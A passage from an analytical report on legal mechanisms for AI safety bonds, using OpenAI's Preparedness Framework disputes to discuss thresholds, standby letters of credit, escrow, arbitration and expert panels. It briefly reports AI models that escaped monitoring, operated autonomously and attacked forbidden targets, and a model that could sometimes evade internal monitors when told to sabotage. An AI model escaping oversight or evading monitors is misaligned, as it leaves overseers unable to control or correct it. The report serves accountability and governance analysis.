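Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several specialists who thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a plain reading would put the models at Critical. But he saw room for dispute in the phrase "all severity levels", since it wasn't clear that the incident had involved the most serious kinds of flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer the question, but said it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by a board committee.

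Johnston's doubt affects only the first of the two routes to Critical. A beneficiary's lawyer would focus on the second, which doesn't mention severity. The panel would then have to decide whether the models' strategy was novel, whether their targets were well protected and how general their goal was. The answers would depend largely on logs that OpenAI held.

The dispute moved to another model on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but did not mention the unreleased model from July.

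Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI as slowing development "as required by the company's preparedness framework". But the framework uses the word "halt", and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra workloads, while other Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI's measures with Anthropic's and concluded that "neither is stopping".

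OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that label, and said the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it fulfilled the purpose of its promise. It acted when it could not rule out Critical, without waiting for proof, and it told the public and the White House. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

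According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. The framework can't be used to judge whether the safeguards met "a Critical standard" because it contains no such standard. Its detailed examples of safeguards and security controls are for the High level.

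How the bond would have fared depends partly on when the duty to halt began.

| Possible start of the duty | What OpenAI did next | Main obstacle for the beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Paused some work and resumed it piece by piece | Proving that a model in the incident was Critical |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Continued some Astra training under stricter controls | "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "reached" |
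| 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | Released Astra two days later | OpenAI had already set new requirements |

The beneficiary's clearest argument about conduct relies on the August date. OpenAI kept training Astra after that date, and training a model is development in any ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI said it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which falls short of halting development. The beneficiary could add that Astra's abilities didn't change on 1 September, when OpenAI only became surer of them, and that a company shouldn't be able to postpone its duty by taking longer to evaluate the model.

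OpenAI could reply that the framework also requires it to add safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which would make no sense if all development had to stop. A stronger reply is that the framework only requires OpenAI to have "specified" the standards, not to publish them, finish implementing them or get anyone else to approve them. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the 7 August post, which already listed new controls, so the duty to halt, taken literally, might have lasted less than a day.

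The beneficiary would point out that a list of controls isn't a standard for judging whether they suffice, and that OpenAI was still raising its requirements for the larger runs later in August. It could also cite the framework's statement that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, since a reader would expect that update to contain the Critical standard. But OpenAI didn't promise to make the update, and the phrase "until we have specified" leaves the specifying to OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have kept its billion dollars under this wording.

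OpenAI announced the overdue update on 18 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would take part in the revision. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A few searches in early December found no rewritten Preparedness Framework. The newest related document they found was OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, which describes safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI therefore appears to have released its first Critical model without a published Critical standard, and still not to have published one three months later.

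In May OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. Its top tier for cyber risk is defined almost the same way as Critical, but its sections on risk tiers and mitigation contain no promise to halt. They allow development to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. If a bond referred only to "the Developer's safety framework", the panel would have to decide which document it meant, so the terms would need to name the document and its version.

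The beneficiary's best claim in July might have rested on the requirements for High models rather than the Critical threshold. In February OpenAI had said that a High model needed misalignment safeguards if it also had long-range autonomy. Nolan reported that the models in the Hugging Face incident had operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. The incident seemed to meet the autonomy condition, so OpenAI could no longer rely on its narrower reading of the framework.

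A claim would have had to rely instead on the words "large-scale internal deployment". According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their cyber abilities. Such a test may not count as a deployment, let alone a large one. If it didn't, the beneficiary would need to show that OpenAI was also using the same models widely inside the company without adequate safeguards. A $1 billion claim could fail on that point even if everybody agreed that the models were dangerous and nobody had been watching them.

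### Who decided inside OpenAI

An internal OpenAI body called the Safety Advisory Group makes the first assessment. It receives one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

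Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, which it can renew. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can ask for information and review and reverse decisions. Employees can report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate. Outsiders have no vote, although the group may ask for independent expert opinions.

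The people who do this work may also have changed during the disputes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Much of this is ordinary management for a company making its own release decisions, including the chief executive's power to overrule advisers, but it becomes a problem if a bond copies the framework unchanged. OpenAI could then argue that the trigger depends on what the Safety Advisory Group found rather than on the facts about the model. The framework also gives the group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. A panel might feel bound to accept a decision that the group had made in good faith, and the beneficiary would have to prove bad faith to collect. To avoid this, the bond would have to state that the panel decides afresh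 whether a model reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient, treating OpenAI's internal decisions only as evidence.

### Who should get the benefit of the doubt?

Under the contract law doctrine of *contra proferentem*, when a term has two reasonable meanings, a court chooses the one that is worse for the party that wrote it. Section 1654 of California's Civil Code contains a version of this rule for uncertainty that the other rules of interpretation cannot remove. The justification is that the drafter was best placed to prevent the uncertainty and shouldn't profit from it.

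The rule fits the February dispute well. OpenAI wrote the framework alone, and said in the system card for the model in question that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. If a panel found both readings reasonable, it would adopt the beneficiary's reading under this rule, but would still have to consider the evidence about autonomy. In the Astra dispute, the rule would help with "halt". It might also help with "specified" if the panel thought that specifying a standard could reasonably mean writing down a test that someone else could apply.

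A beneficiary couldn't count on this rule, however. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court treated it as a last resort for when a court cannot determine what the parties meant. It carries less weight when both sides had lawyers and negotiated the text, and many commercial contracts exclude it. California also has a conflicting rule in Section 1442 of the same code, which requires courts to interpret a condition involving a forfeiture strictly against the party who benefits from it, which here would be the public trust. If the bond didn't address this, the panel could be left with two rules and no clear way to choose between them.

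How the panel resolves doubtful wording could greatly change the developer's expected loss. Suppose that to win the Astra case the beneficiary must persuade the panel that the model was Critical, that "halt" means a complete stop, and that OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard. If the beneficiary has an independent 60 per cent chance of succeeding on each point, the chance that the panel finds a breach (f in the earlier formula) is about 0.22. Detection is certain, because OpenAI announced the facts itself. With the other values from the starting example (e = 0.9 and w = 0.5), p is about 0.097 and the expected loss on $1 billion is $97 million. If the bond told the panel to resolve doubtful wording against the developer, and that settled the second and third points in the beneficiary's favour, f would rise to 0.6 and the expected loss to $270 million.

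Such a clause has drawbacks too. A developer that expected to lose every argument about wording would promise less, or word its promises so narrowly that they covered very little. It might also become less candid. The beneficiary's best evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's announcement that it couldn't rule out Critical, and a company with a billion dollars at stake might put off the tests that would lead to such an announcement. The clause should therefore apply only to disputes about what the words mean, and not to whether a model was in fact Critical or autonomous, because bad drafting doesn't cause uncertainty about those facts.

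The bond's terms could also let the developer ask the panel for a ruling in advance. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have asked whether the misalignment safeguards applied to a model without long-range autonomy, and the panel would have answered within, say, ten working days. A developer that asked and followed the answer couldn't forfeit the bond over that point. If it went ahead without asking, the panel would resolve any doubt about the wording against the developer. In the Astra case, OpenAI would have had to ask whether "halt" allowed training to continue under stricter controls, and to stop that training until it had an answer. Ten days is a long time to wait when a rival is about to launch, so the panel would need specialists on call, and someone would have to pay them even in years with no requests.

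## Can a bank or escrow agent pay out on documents alone?

A panel ruling on OpenAI's promise to halt could have taken months to decide what "specified" meant, and OpenAI would have lost nothing in the meantime. A bank can remove that wait by promising, for a fee, to pay the beneficiary when it receives certain documents, without investigating whether anybody broke a promise. This is called an on-demand guarantee or, in the form that began in the United States, a standby letter of credit. Builders and exporters use both to reassure their customers, and the two would work in nearly the same way for a safety bond.

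### From application to reimbursement

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gives the public trust a $1 billion standby letter of credit instead of depositing cash. The developer applies to a bank and agrees to repay whatever the bank pays out. The bank charges a fee and will probably want collateral, so a company with weak credit may tie up almost as much money as it would in a deposit. Once the bank issues the standby, neither the bank nor the developer can cancel it without the trust's consent.

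To collect, the trust sends the bank a signed demand and any other documents the standby lists. The bank checks the documents against the standby's terms and pays if they match. Under section 5-108 of New York's Uniform Commercial Code, *Issuer's rights and obligations* (New York State Senate), the developer must repay the bank by the day the bank pays.

A US appeals court explained in *3Com Corporation v. Banco do Brasil, S.A.* (1999) that such a transaction involves three separate relationships. Here they would be the developer's promise to the trust, the developer's agreement with the bank, and the bank's promise to the trust. Under what lawyers call the independence principle, a dispute about the developer's promise doesn't excuse the bank from keeping its own. The bank has to pay even if the developer swears it kept its promise, and even if the developer is bankrupt and can't repay the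 bank.

Under an ordinary guarantee, by contrast, the beneficiary must prove that the debtor is liable before it can get judgment against the bank, according to seminar notes from Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. In *Esal Commodities v Oriental Credit Ltd* (1985), Lord Justice Ackner said that if payment depended on an actual breach, a bank could safely pay only if a court had given judgment or the seller clearly admitted the breach.

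### What the bank checks

Because the bank looks only at documents, a badly drafted condition can end up having no effect. Suppose a standby promises $1 billion "if the Developer releases a model above the threshold" but lists no document to prove the release. The bank cannot test models, so it must disregard the condition and may have to pay on the trust's demand alone. The official comment that the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code gives a similar example. If a standby calls for an award by a "duly appointed arbitrator", the bank need not find out whether the arbitrator was duly appointed. According to the comment, a factual condition that is central to the bank's promise may take the instrument outside letter-of-credit law.

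Describing the auditor as "independent" or "qualified" doesn't help much either, so the standby has to name the auditor. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC)'s *Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees* (2010), known as URDG 758, contains the usual rules for on-demand guarantees. Under these rules, anyone except the applicant and the beneficiary can issue a document that must come from an "independent" or "qualified" issuer. A friend of the trust's chair could therefore issue a certificate required from an "independent auditor".

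The documents must comply strictly with the terms, although banks should overlook obvious slips, such as the misspelling "Jeneral Motors" in an example from the official comment. Under the main rules for standbys, *International Standby Practices (ISP98)* (UNCITRAL, 2000), the beneficiary must reproduce even typing errors if the standby demands "exact" or "identical" wording. Chivizhe (2022) argues that strictness about statements of breach has led banks to reject demands, which has threatened the commercial use of demand guarantees. A safety bond could avoid most of these problems by attaching a form for the trust to fill in.

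The parties choose a set of rules by naming it in the instrument. A third set, ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), or UCP 600, is mainly for letters of credit that pay for goods but can also apply to standbys. Trade Finance Global's *UCP600 Infographic* (2018) lists UCP 600's time limit for examining documents as five banking days.

| Rules | Bank's time to examine a demand | Does the beneficiary have to allege a breach? |
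|---|---|---|
| UCP 600 | At most 5 banking days | Only if the credit asks for it |
| ISP98 | Up to 3 business days is acceptable, more than 7 is too long | Only if the standby asks for it, and a bare allegation will usually do |
| URDG 758 | 5 business days | Yes, indicating what the breach was, unless the guarantee excludes this |

Even under URDG 758, the allegation of breach can be brief. According to an ICC decision, the rules give no guidance on how much detail it needs. A bank that finds a fault in the documents must list its objections within the time limit, or it generally loses the right to rely on them.

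### Paying first and arguing later

The developer can still dispute the claim, but only by suing to get its money back. Under *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-110* (Public.Law, 2014), when a beneficiary collects payment, it guarantees to the applicant that its demand did not violate any agreement between them. If the trust was not entitled to collect, the developer could sue it for breaking that guarantee. The developer could also argue that the sum was a penalty. The trust therefore has to keep the money safe until the dispute is over, in case it has to return it.

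Litigation over a billion dollars is slow, so it matters who holds the money in the meantime. At 5 per cent interest, holding $1 billion for two years is worth about $100 million. A developer therefore gains from every adjournment unless it has already paid, in which case it wants a quick hearing.

Courts will stop a payment only in extreme cases. In the classic case, *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a buyer of bristles from India alleged that the seller had filled fifty crates with cow hair and rubbish, obtained shipping papers that described them as bristles, and sought payment under a letter of credit. The New York Supreme Court, a trial court, had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. It held that the independence principle did not protect a seller whose fraud the bank had learned of before paying. A complaint about quality alone would not have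 been enough.

English law is at least as hard on the applicant. In *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978), an English company agreed to build greenhouses in Libya for £502,030. Barclays guaranteed 10 per cent of the price, payable "on demand without proof or conditions". The Libyan customers never provided the letter of credit they had promised, so the supplier abandoned the contract, and the customers claimed the £50,203 anyway. Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, thought that on the known facts only the customers were in default. The court still refused to stop the payment, because nobody had established a clear fraud that the bank had notice of. The supplier's poor prospects of suing for the money in Libya made no difference. A few months earlier, in *R D Harbottle (Mercantile) Limited v National Westminster Bank Limited* (1978), Mr Justice Kerr had described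 the balance of convenience as "hopelessly weighted" against applicants for an injunction.

In New York, section 5-109 of the code, *Fraud and forgery* (New York State Senate, 2014), sets four conditions for an injunction:

- The applicant is more likely than not to prove forgery or material fraud, and the person demanding payment is not one of the innocent third parties whom the section protects.
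- Anyone whom the order might harm has adequate protection against loss.
- The case meets the state's ordinary requirements for an injunction.
- The law on drafts and deferred payments that the bank has already accepted does not prohibit the order.

A bank acting in good faith may pay despite alleged fraud, unless a court has ordered it not to. In 3Com, the court held that a bank could refuse a demand that rested on a claim of breach only if that claim was "clearly untenable".

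By that standard, OpenAI could hardly have stopped a demand over GPT-5.3-Codex. The beneficiary's reading of the framework was reasonable, and arguably the better one, so alleging a breach would not have been fraud. If the trust had held a standby letter of credit payable on its own statement, OpenAI would have lost a billion dollars within about a week and then had to sue to recover it.

The developer may also learn of the demand too late to reach a judge. ISP98 does not require the bank to tell the applicant (here, the developer) that a demand has arrived, while URDG 758 requires it to do so without delay. A safety bond under ISP98 should therefore require the bank to notify the developer.

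Singapore's courts will also grant an injunction against a demand that is unconscionable, which includes serious unfairness or bad faith short of fraud. In *GHL v Unitrack* (1999), the beneficiary claimed the full amount of a bond set at 10 per cent of the contract price, although the parties had since reduced the price. The Court of Appeal treated the claim as unconscionable. The applicant still needs a strong case at the outset, and the same court held in *CKR v Asplenium* (2015) that parties can agree to exclude unconscionability as a ground.

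Canadian law may also be starting to accept grounds other than fraud for blocking payment. *Beyond Fraud* (Valo and Rotterdam) discusses a Saskatchewan decision that casts doubt on whether beneficiaries can ignore conditions they accepted to obtain the letter of credit. According to Mondaq's *When findings of fraud can undo the guarantee*, one US appeals court would allow an injunction if the underlying contract plainly forbids the demand. This suggests a modest protection for a safety bond. The developer and the trust could agree that the trust may not demand payment until a cure period ends. A judge could enforce that deadline without deciding whether a model was dangerous.

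### What a threat is worth

Lord Denning recognised that a customer could call on a guarantee over a trivial breach, or no breach at all. The guarantee then amounts to a discount, and a wise supplier will quote a higher price to allow for it. But an AI developer isn't selling anything to the public trust, so it can't raise its price and can only refuse the bond or promise less.

The trust could benefit just by threatening to make an unfair demand. Suppose the developer would have an 80 per cent chance of recovering its $1 billion, without interest, two years after such a demand. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that chance is worth about $726 million today, so the demand would cost the developer about $274 million before legal fees. A developer that had kept every promise might still give the trust almost that much to prevent the demand. The trust could ask for money or for something unrelated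 to the bond, such as support for a law it favours. Sending forfeited money to a third party would make an actual demand less tempting, but it would do little to prevent such threats.

Shortly before a guarantee expires, beneficiaries often tell the bank to "extend or pay", threatening to collect the money unless the guarantee is extended. Under URDG 758, the bank may suspend payment for up to 30 days while it considers an extension. If it doesn't grant one, it must pay a demand that complies. A trust might need an extension to finish an investigation if the developer could otherwise wait for the bond to expire. But a trust could also use the threat without good reason, to turn a three-year bond into a five-year one.

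### When the money is in escrow

An escrow agent holds the developer's money, whereas a guarantor only promises to pay. In a typical commercial escrow, the agent releases the money when both sides sign a joint instruction, or when one side delivers a final decision from a court or arbitrator named in the agreement. Some agreements also let the agent pay a claim if the other side doesn't object within a set period, such as 30 days. The agent doesn't judge the dispute, and the agreement usually protects it from liability for honest mistakes.

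If the parties disagree and nobody has ruled, the agent keeps the money frozen. If both sides threaten to sue, the agent can usually hand the money to a court and let them argue there, a procedure called interpleader in American law. Freezing the money protects a compliant developer from a sudden demand, but it also makes stalling easy for one that has broken its promise. If joint instructions were the only way to release the money, a developer in breach could prevent forfeiture by refusing to sign.

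### Choosing the document

Whoever controls the document that releases the money is in effect the adjudicator.

| Document | Who in effect decides | Likely time to payment | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary's bare statement | The beneficiary | About a week | False forfeiture |
| Named auditor's certificate of breach | The auditor | About a week after the certificate | Missed breach |
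| Arbitral award | The arbitrators | Often a year or more | Missed breach |
| Regulator's final order | The regulator, then any court that hears an appeal | Possibly several years | Missed breach |
| No certificate of compliance by a set date | The certifier | A few weeks after the date | False forfeiture |

The bare statement is the simplest document and the easiest to abuse. Its one advantage is that a developer can hardly delay payment by hiding evidence, since the trust needs none. But q, the chance that a compliant developer loses its bond, then depends almost entirely on the trust's honesty and judgment.

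Requiring an auditor's certificate of breach means that the trust can't collect the money on its own. This makes an unfair demand much harder, provided that the auditor is actually independent. But if the developer can keep evidence from the auditor, it can easily avoid forfeiting the bond, because the auditor can't certify a breach without evidence. The auditor may also hesitate to certify a breach when doing so will cost its client a billion dollars.

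If payment requires an arbitral award, the parties argue their dispute before the developer has to pay. Under ISP98, the bank accepts an award that appears to come from the right tribunal and has a suitable title, a signature, a date and a certification. It doesn't review the reasoning. The bank's promise is still valuable after the award, because the trust can collect from the bank without pursuing the losing developer's assets.

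However, the standby has to outlast the arbitration. A clause that renews it automatically every year can help, if it also lets the trust draw the money into escrow when the bank gives notice that it won't renew. In the 3Com case, Banco do Brasil issued a $250,000 standby with automatic renewal and tried to end it with a telex that began "Please cancel". The court found this too ambiguous to stop the renewal, and the bank had to pay.

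A regulator's order has the same strengths and is probably slower still. A bank can't tell from an order whether someone has appealed, so a standby that requires a "final" order should ask for a second document, such as a court official's certificate that no appeal is pending. If the order or award sets an amount, the trust should claim no more than that. Under URDG 758, a demand fails if the supporting documents add up to less than the sum demanded.

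None of these documents should need the developer's signature, because that would let the developer veto payment. ISP98 advises against such a requirement, but if the standby contains one, the bank can't waive it.

Suppose the bond is forfeited unless a laboratory certifies that the developer has complied. A developer that shuts the laboratory out prevents it from certifying a breach, but also from certifying compliance. Because the developer needs that certificate to keep its money, it has a strong reason to provide the evidence.

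ISP98 and URDG 758 differ on how a bank can establish that a document never arrived. Under ISP98, the bank can check its own records of which documents it received and when. Under URDG 758, it can check only its records of money entering or leaving accounts. Under either set of rules, it is safer to have the laboratory deliver its certificates to the bank and, if none arrives, to require the trust to sign a statement saying so.

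### One missed certificate

Suppose a New York bank has issued a $200 million standby letter of credit under ISP98. The developer has promised not to release a model until a named laboratory signs a passing report on it. After each quarter, the laboratory has a month to inspect the developer's release records and send the bank a certificate that every released model had passed.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
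|---|---|
| Friday 30 April | The deadline for the first quarter's certificate passes, and the bank has received nothing |
| Monday 3 May | The trust notifies the developer and the laboratory, which starts a cure period of ten business days |
| Monday 17 May | The cure period ends without a certificate |
| Tuesday 18 May | The trust sends the bank its demand and a signed statement that no certificate arrived |
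| Friday 21 May | The bank checks the papers and its delivery records and pays $200 million, which the developer repays the same day |

The bank pays three weeks after the missed deadline. A slower bank could have taken until 27 May, the seventh business day after the demand, if it could show that it needed the time. Nobody has decided whether the developer released an untested model. The laboratory may have refused to sign because the developer did, or every model may have passed and the laboratory was in a dispute with the developer over fees.

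There would be 12 such deadlines over three years. If a compliant developer had a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, its chance of losing the money at least once would be about 11 per cent. A cure period that cut the chance per deadline to 0.1 per cent would reduce the overall chance to about 1.2 per cent. Naming a substitute laboratory would also help, because ten business days would be little use to a developer whose only permitted certifier had closed.

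Whether the developer can get the $200 million back depends on what it promised. If it promised only to keep untested models off the market, it can sue and prove that it kept that promise. If it promised that the certificate would arrive, the missing certificate is itself the breach, and a perfect testing record may not help. The agreement should therefore treat the missing certificate as grounds for moving the money, not as proof of guilt. The bank would pay the $200 million into escrow on 21 May, and the agent would return it if the developer proved to a panel within, say, six months that every model had passed. Otherwise, the agent would pay the trust. A guilty developer would then gain nothing by delay, though an honest one could still lose the use of its money for half a year.

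## Should an arbitrator, an expert or a committee decide?

In the last example, an escrow agent would hold $200 million until a panel decided whether the developer had released an untested model. A panel could probably settle that from release records. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raised the harder question of whether a model had "long-range autonomy". OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this, and the evidence was mixed. Who weighs such evidence affects how long the decision takes, what it costs, whether the public hears about it and how easily the loser can reopen it.

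### Arbitration

Arbitrators are private judges. In a large commercial case, each side usually appoints one, and those two or an institution choose a third to preside. The tribunal can order both sides to hand over documents. It hears witnesses and lawyers, then issues a written decision called an award. The parties can appoint people who know something about machine learning, although most people who have run a billion-dollar case are lawyers.

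A tribunal has little direct power over outsiders such as testing companies and cloud providers, which never agreed to arbitrate but may hold some of the best evidence in a safety dispute. UK Parliament's *Arbitration Act 2025* (2025) now lets English courts make orders against such third parties in support of an arbitration, for instance to preserve evidence. The Act also requires arbitrators to disclose anything that might reasonably cast doubt on their impartiality, including facts they don't know but should. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it lets a tribunal use a shortened procedure to dispose of a claim or defence that has no real prospect of success. That would help against a developer that is stalling, but it wouldn't have shortened the Codex dispute, because both readings of OpenAI's framework were defensible. According to Morgan Lewis' *UK Arbitration Act 2025 to Enter into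 Force on 1 August* (2025), the changes apply to arbitrations begun on or after 1 August 2025.

American courts will rarely overturn an arbitrator's award because of a legal mistake. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a court should overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The arbitrator ruled for the tenant, and a district court overturned the award for legal error. The Supreme Court held that the parties couldn't add legal error to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award, which cover problems such as fraud, misconduct and arbitrators exceeding their powers. It left open whether state law might allow wider review.

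In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 allows an appeal on a point of law, with the court's permission, unless the parties have excluded it, as several standard sets of arbitration rules do. A safety bond may be better off keeping that appeal, because developers copy one another's wording and a public judgment on what "halt further development" means would be useful in other cases. Arbitral awards usually stay confidential, so a tribunal could find that a widely used model was dangerous without its users learning of it. The bond can prevent this by requiring the parties to publish the award, minus any details that would help an attacker.

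Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign arbitral awards, with few exceptions. Companies often choose arbitration for this reason, but enforceability matters less for a safety bond because a bank or an escrow agent already has the money and can pay when it receives the award. The convention would matter more if a foreign beneficiary collected the bond on demand and the developer later won an award for repayment.

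### Putting one question to a specialist

In an expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to answer a defined question and agree to accept the answer. Haynes Boone's *You Do the Maths* (2026) lists typical subjects, including share valuations, royalty calculations and whether goods meet a specification or performance criteria. Whether a model meets a capability threshold is a question of the same type. The accountants MacGregor and Maclay (2017) recommend the procedure for technical disputes because it is quick and cheap. In the UK, the expert doesn't have to give reasons.

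The leading English case is *Jones and others v Sherwood Computer Services plc* (Estates Gazette), decided in 1989 and published in the law reports in 1992. The parties to a company sale disagreed about the amount of certain sales, and a firm of accountants certified the figure that the buyer's own accountants thought correct. The sellers sued, saying the figure was wrong. The court held them to it because the firm had done what the contract asked. A party can escape an expert's decision if there was fraud or if the expert materially departed from the instructions, for example by valuing the wrong company's shares. A later judge said that an expert's mistaken answer still binds the parties unless the expert answered the wrong question, in which case it has no effect.

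This can produce odd results when technology improves. In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), the parties to an oil sale had agreed to accept an inspector's measurement of the cargo's density, but the inspector used a more accurate method than the one in the contract. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Test* recounts that the sellers called the change immaterial because the cargo would have met the specification either way. They lost, and the measurement didn't bind the buyers. If a bond names one version of a benchmark and the laboratory sensibly uses a newer one, the loser could attack the result on the same ground. The bond should therefore specify who may approve a substitute test and require that approval before anyone sees the score.

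Many contracts also allow a challenge for "manifest error", but this adds little. CMS's *Court of Appeal confirms test for “manifest error” in football expert determination* describes a 2026 case about West Ham United's stadium. When an investor bought into the club, an expert decided that an £18 million option premium counted towards a payment due to the stadium's leaseholder, which raised the payment by £3.6 million. The High Court found manifest errors in the expert's reading of the contract. The Court of Appeal restored the decision. It accepted that the club's reading might be correct, but an error is manifest only if it is so obvious "as to admit of no difference of opinion".

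Under that test, an expert with authority over the whole Codex dispute could have chosen either reading of OpenAI's framework, and no court would have interfered. A machine learning researcher's decision on how two columns of a table relate to each other would have been close to final.

### How to divide the Codex dispute

In *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011), the English Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hoffmann's useful distinction between ambiguous and imprecise words. Ambiguous words have one correct meaning, which a court can find, and an expert who acts on the wrong meaning may have exceeded the authority the parties gave. Imprecise words leave the decision-maker to judge whether the facts meet the description.

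The phrase "in conjunction with" was ambiguous because it could mean either that OpenAI's misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy or that they didn't. "Enough autonomy" to carry out something like a serious cyberattack is imprecise, and people who build and test such systems are better placed than lawyers to judge it. A bond could divide the work between lawyers and these technical experts.

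1. An arbitrator decides, within 30 days, which safeguards the framework required and what difference autonomy makes.
2. The arbitrator settles the exact question for the experts, after hearing both sides on a draft.
3. Three experts test the model as it stood at the time, with the tools that OpenAI's staff had, and answer within 45 days.
4. The arbitrator treats that answer as binding, decides whether there was a breach and issues an award that the bank or escrow agent can act on.

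If the second and fourth steps take two weeks each, the whole process takes 103 days. Starting the tests on the first day would save about six weeks, at the risk of paying for tests that the arbitrator's reading makes unnecessary.

The second step is likely to cause most of the trouble. Suppose the arbitrator asks the experts whether the model can break into a test network without human help in at least half of its attempts. If it succeeds in four out of ten, the answer is no, but it would have been yes if the arbitrator had written "at least a third". OpenAI's framework contained no such number, so an arbitrator who supplied one would in effect be deciding the technical question while appearing only to frame it. The bond should state the number from the start, or the experts should have the authority to judge what success rate is enough.

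The two roles also need a clear boundary, because a party that dislikes the experts' answer will say they decided a legal question. In the Barclays case, a hedge fund partnership had agreed to send disputes over profit allocations to an accountant, who could also interpret the agreement and decide how far his own authority extended. The Court of Appeal held that a court always has the final say on whether a dispute falls within an expert's authority. It also doubted that sensible businesspeople would want an accountant, advised by a lawyer, to decide what their agreement meant in general. No statute governs how an expert proceeds, and courts rarely consider complaints that the process was unfair, so the bond must set out basic protections, such as each side's right to comment on the test design.

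OpenAI once agreed to put a question about AI capability, though not safety, to outside experts. Its agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft certain rights only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions. Under the 2023 agreement, as reported a year later, AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, under a revised agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later the companies made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement provided "greater predictability".

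The panel apparently never ruled on anything, so this history is weak evidence of how well experts would do. It does suggest that two sophisticated companies, when a lot of money depended on a vague capability, preferred in the end to remove the question. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from that declaration, but a developer with a bond at stake would never declare its own model autonomous, so the beneficiary must be able to start the process.

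### Boards that exist before the dispute

Construction companies also need quick technical decisions, and many of them appoint the decision-makers before anything goes wrong. The standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, provide for a dispute board of one or three people. According to Gowling WLG's *A guide to dispute resolution under FIDIC*, the 2017 versions make this a standing board, which follows the project from the start and also tries to prevent disputes. If a dispute arises, the board has 84 days to give a reasoned decision, and the loser must "pay now, argue later". According to Pinsent Masons, a dissatisfied party then has 28 days to give notice, after which the two sides must try to settle before either can go to arbitration. If neither gives notice in time, the decision becomes final.

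In the UK, a party to most construction contracts has a legal right to refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time, and the adjudicator has 28 days to decide. The party that referred the dispute can agree to another 14 days, and any longer extension needs both sides' consent. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally settles the dispute.

*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports that the bodies that nominate adjudicators received 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024, the most on record. Only 16 per cent of the practitioners surveyed said that cases typically finished within 28 days, while 48 per cent said 29 to 42 days and 32 per cent said 43 to 75. The adjudicator's median total fee was between £12,001 and £14,000.

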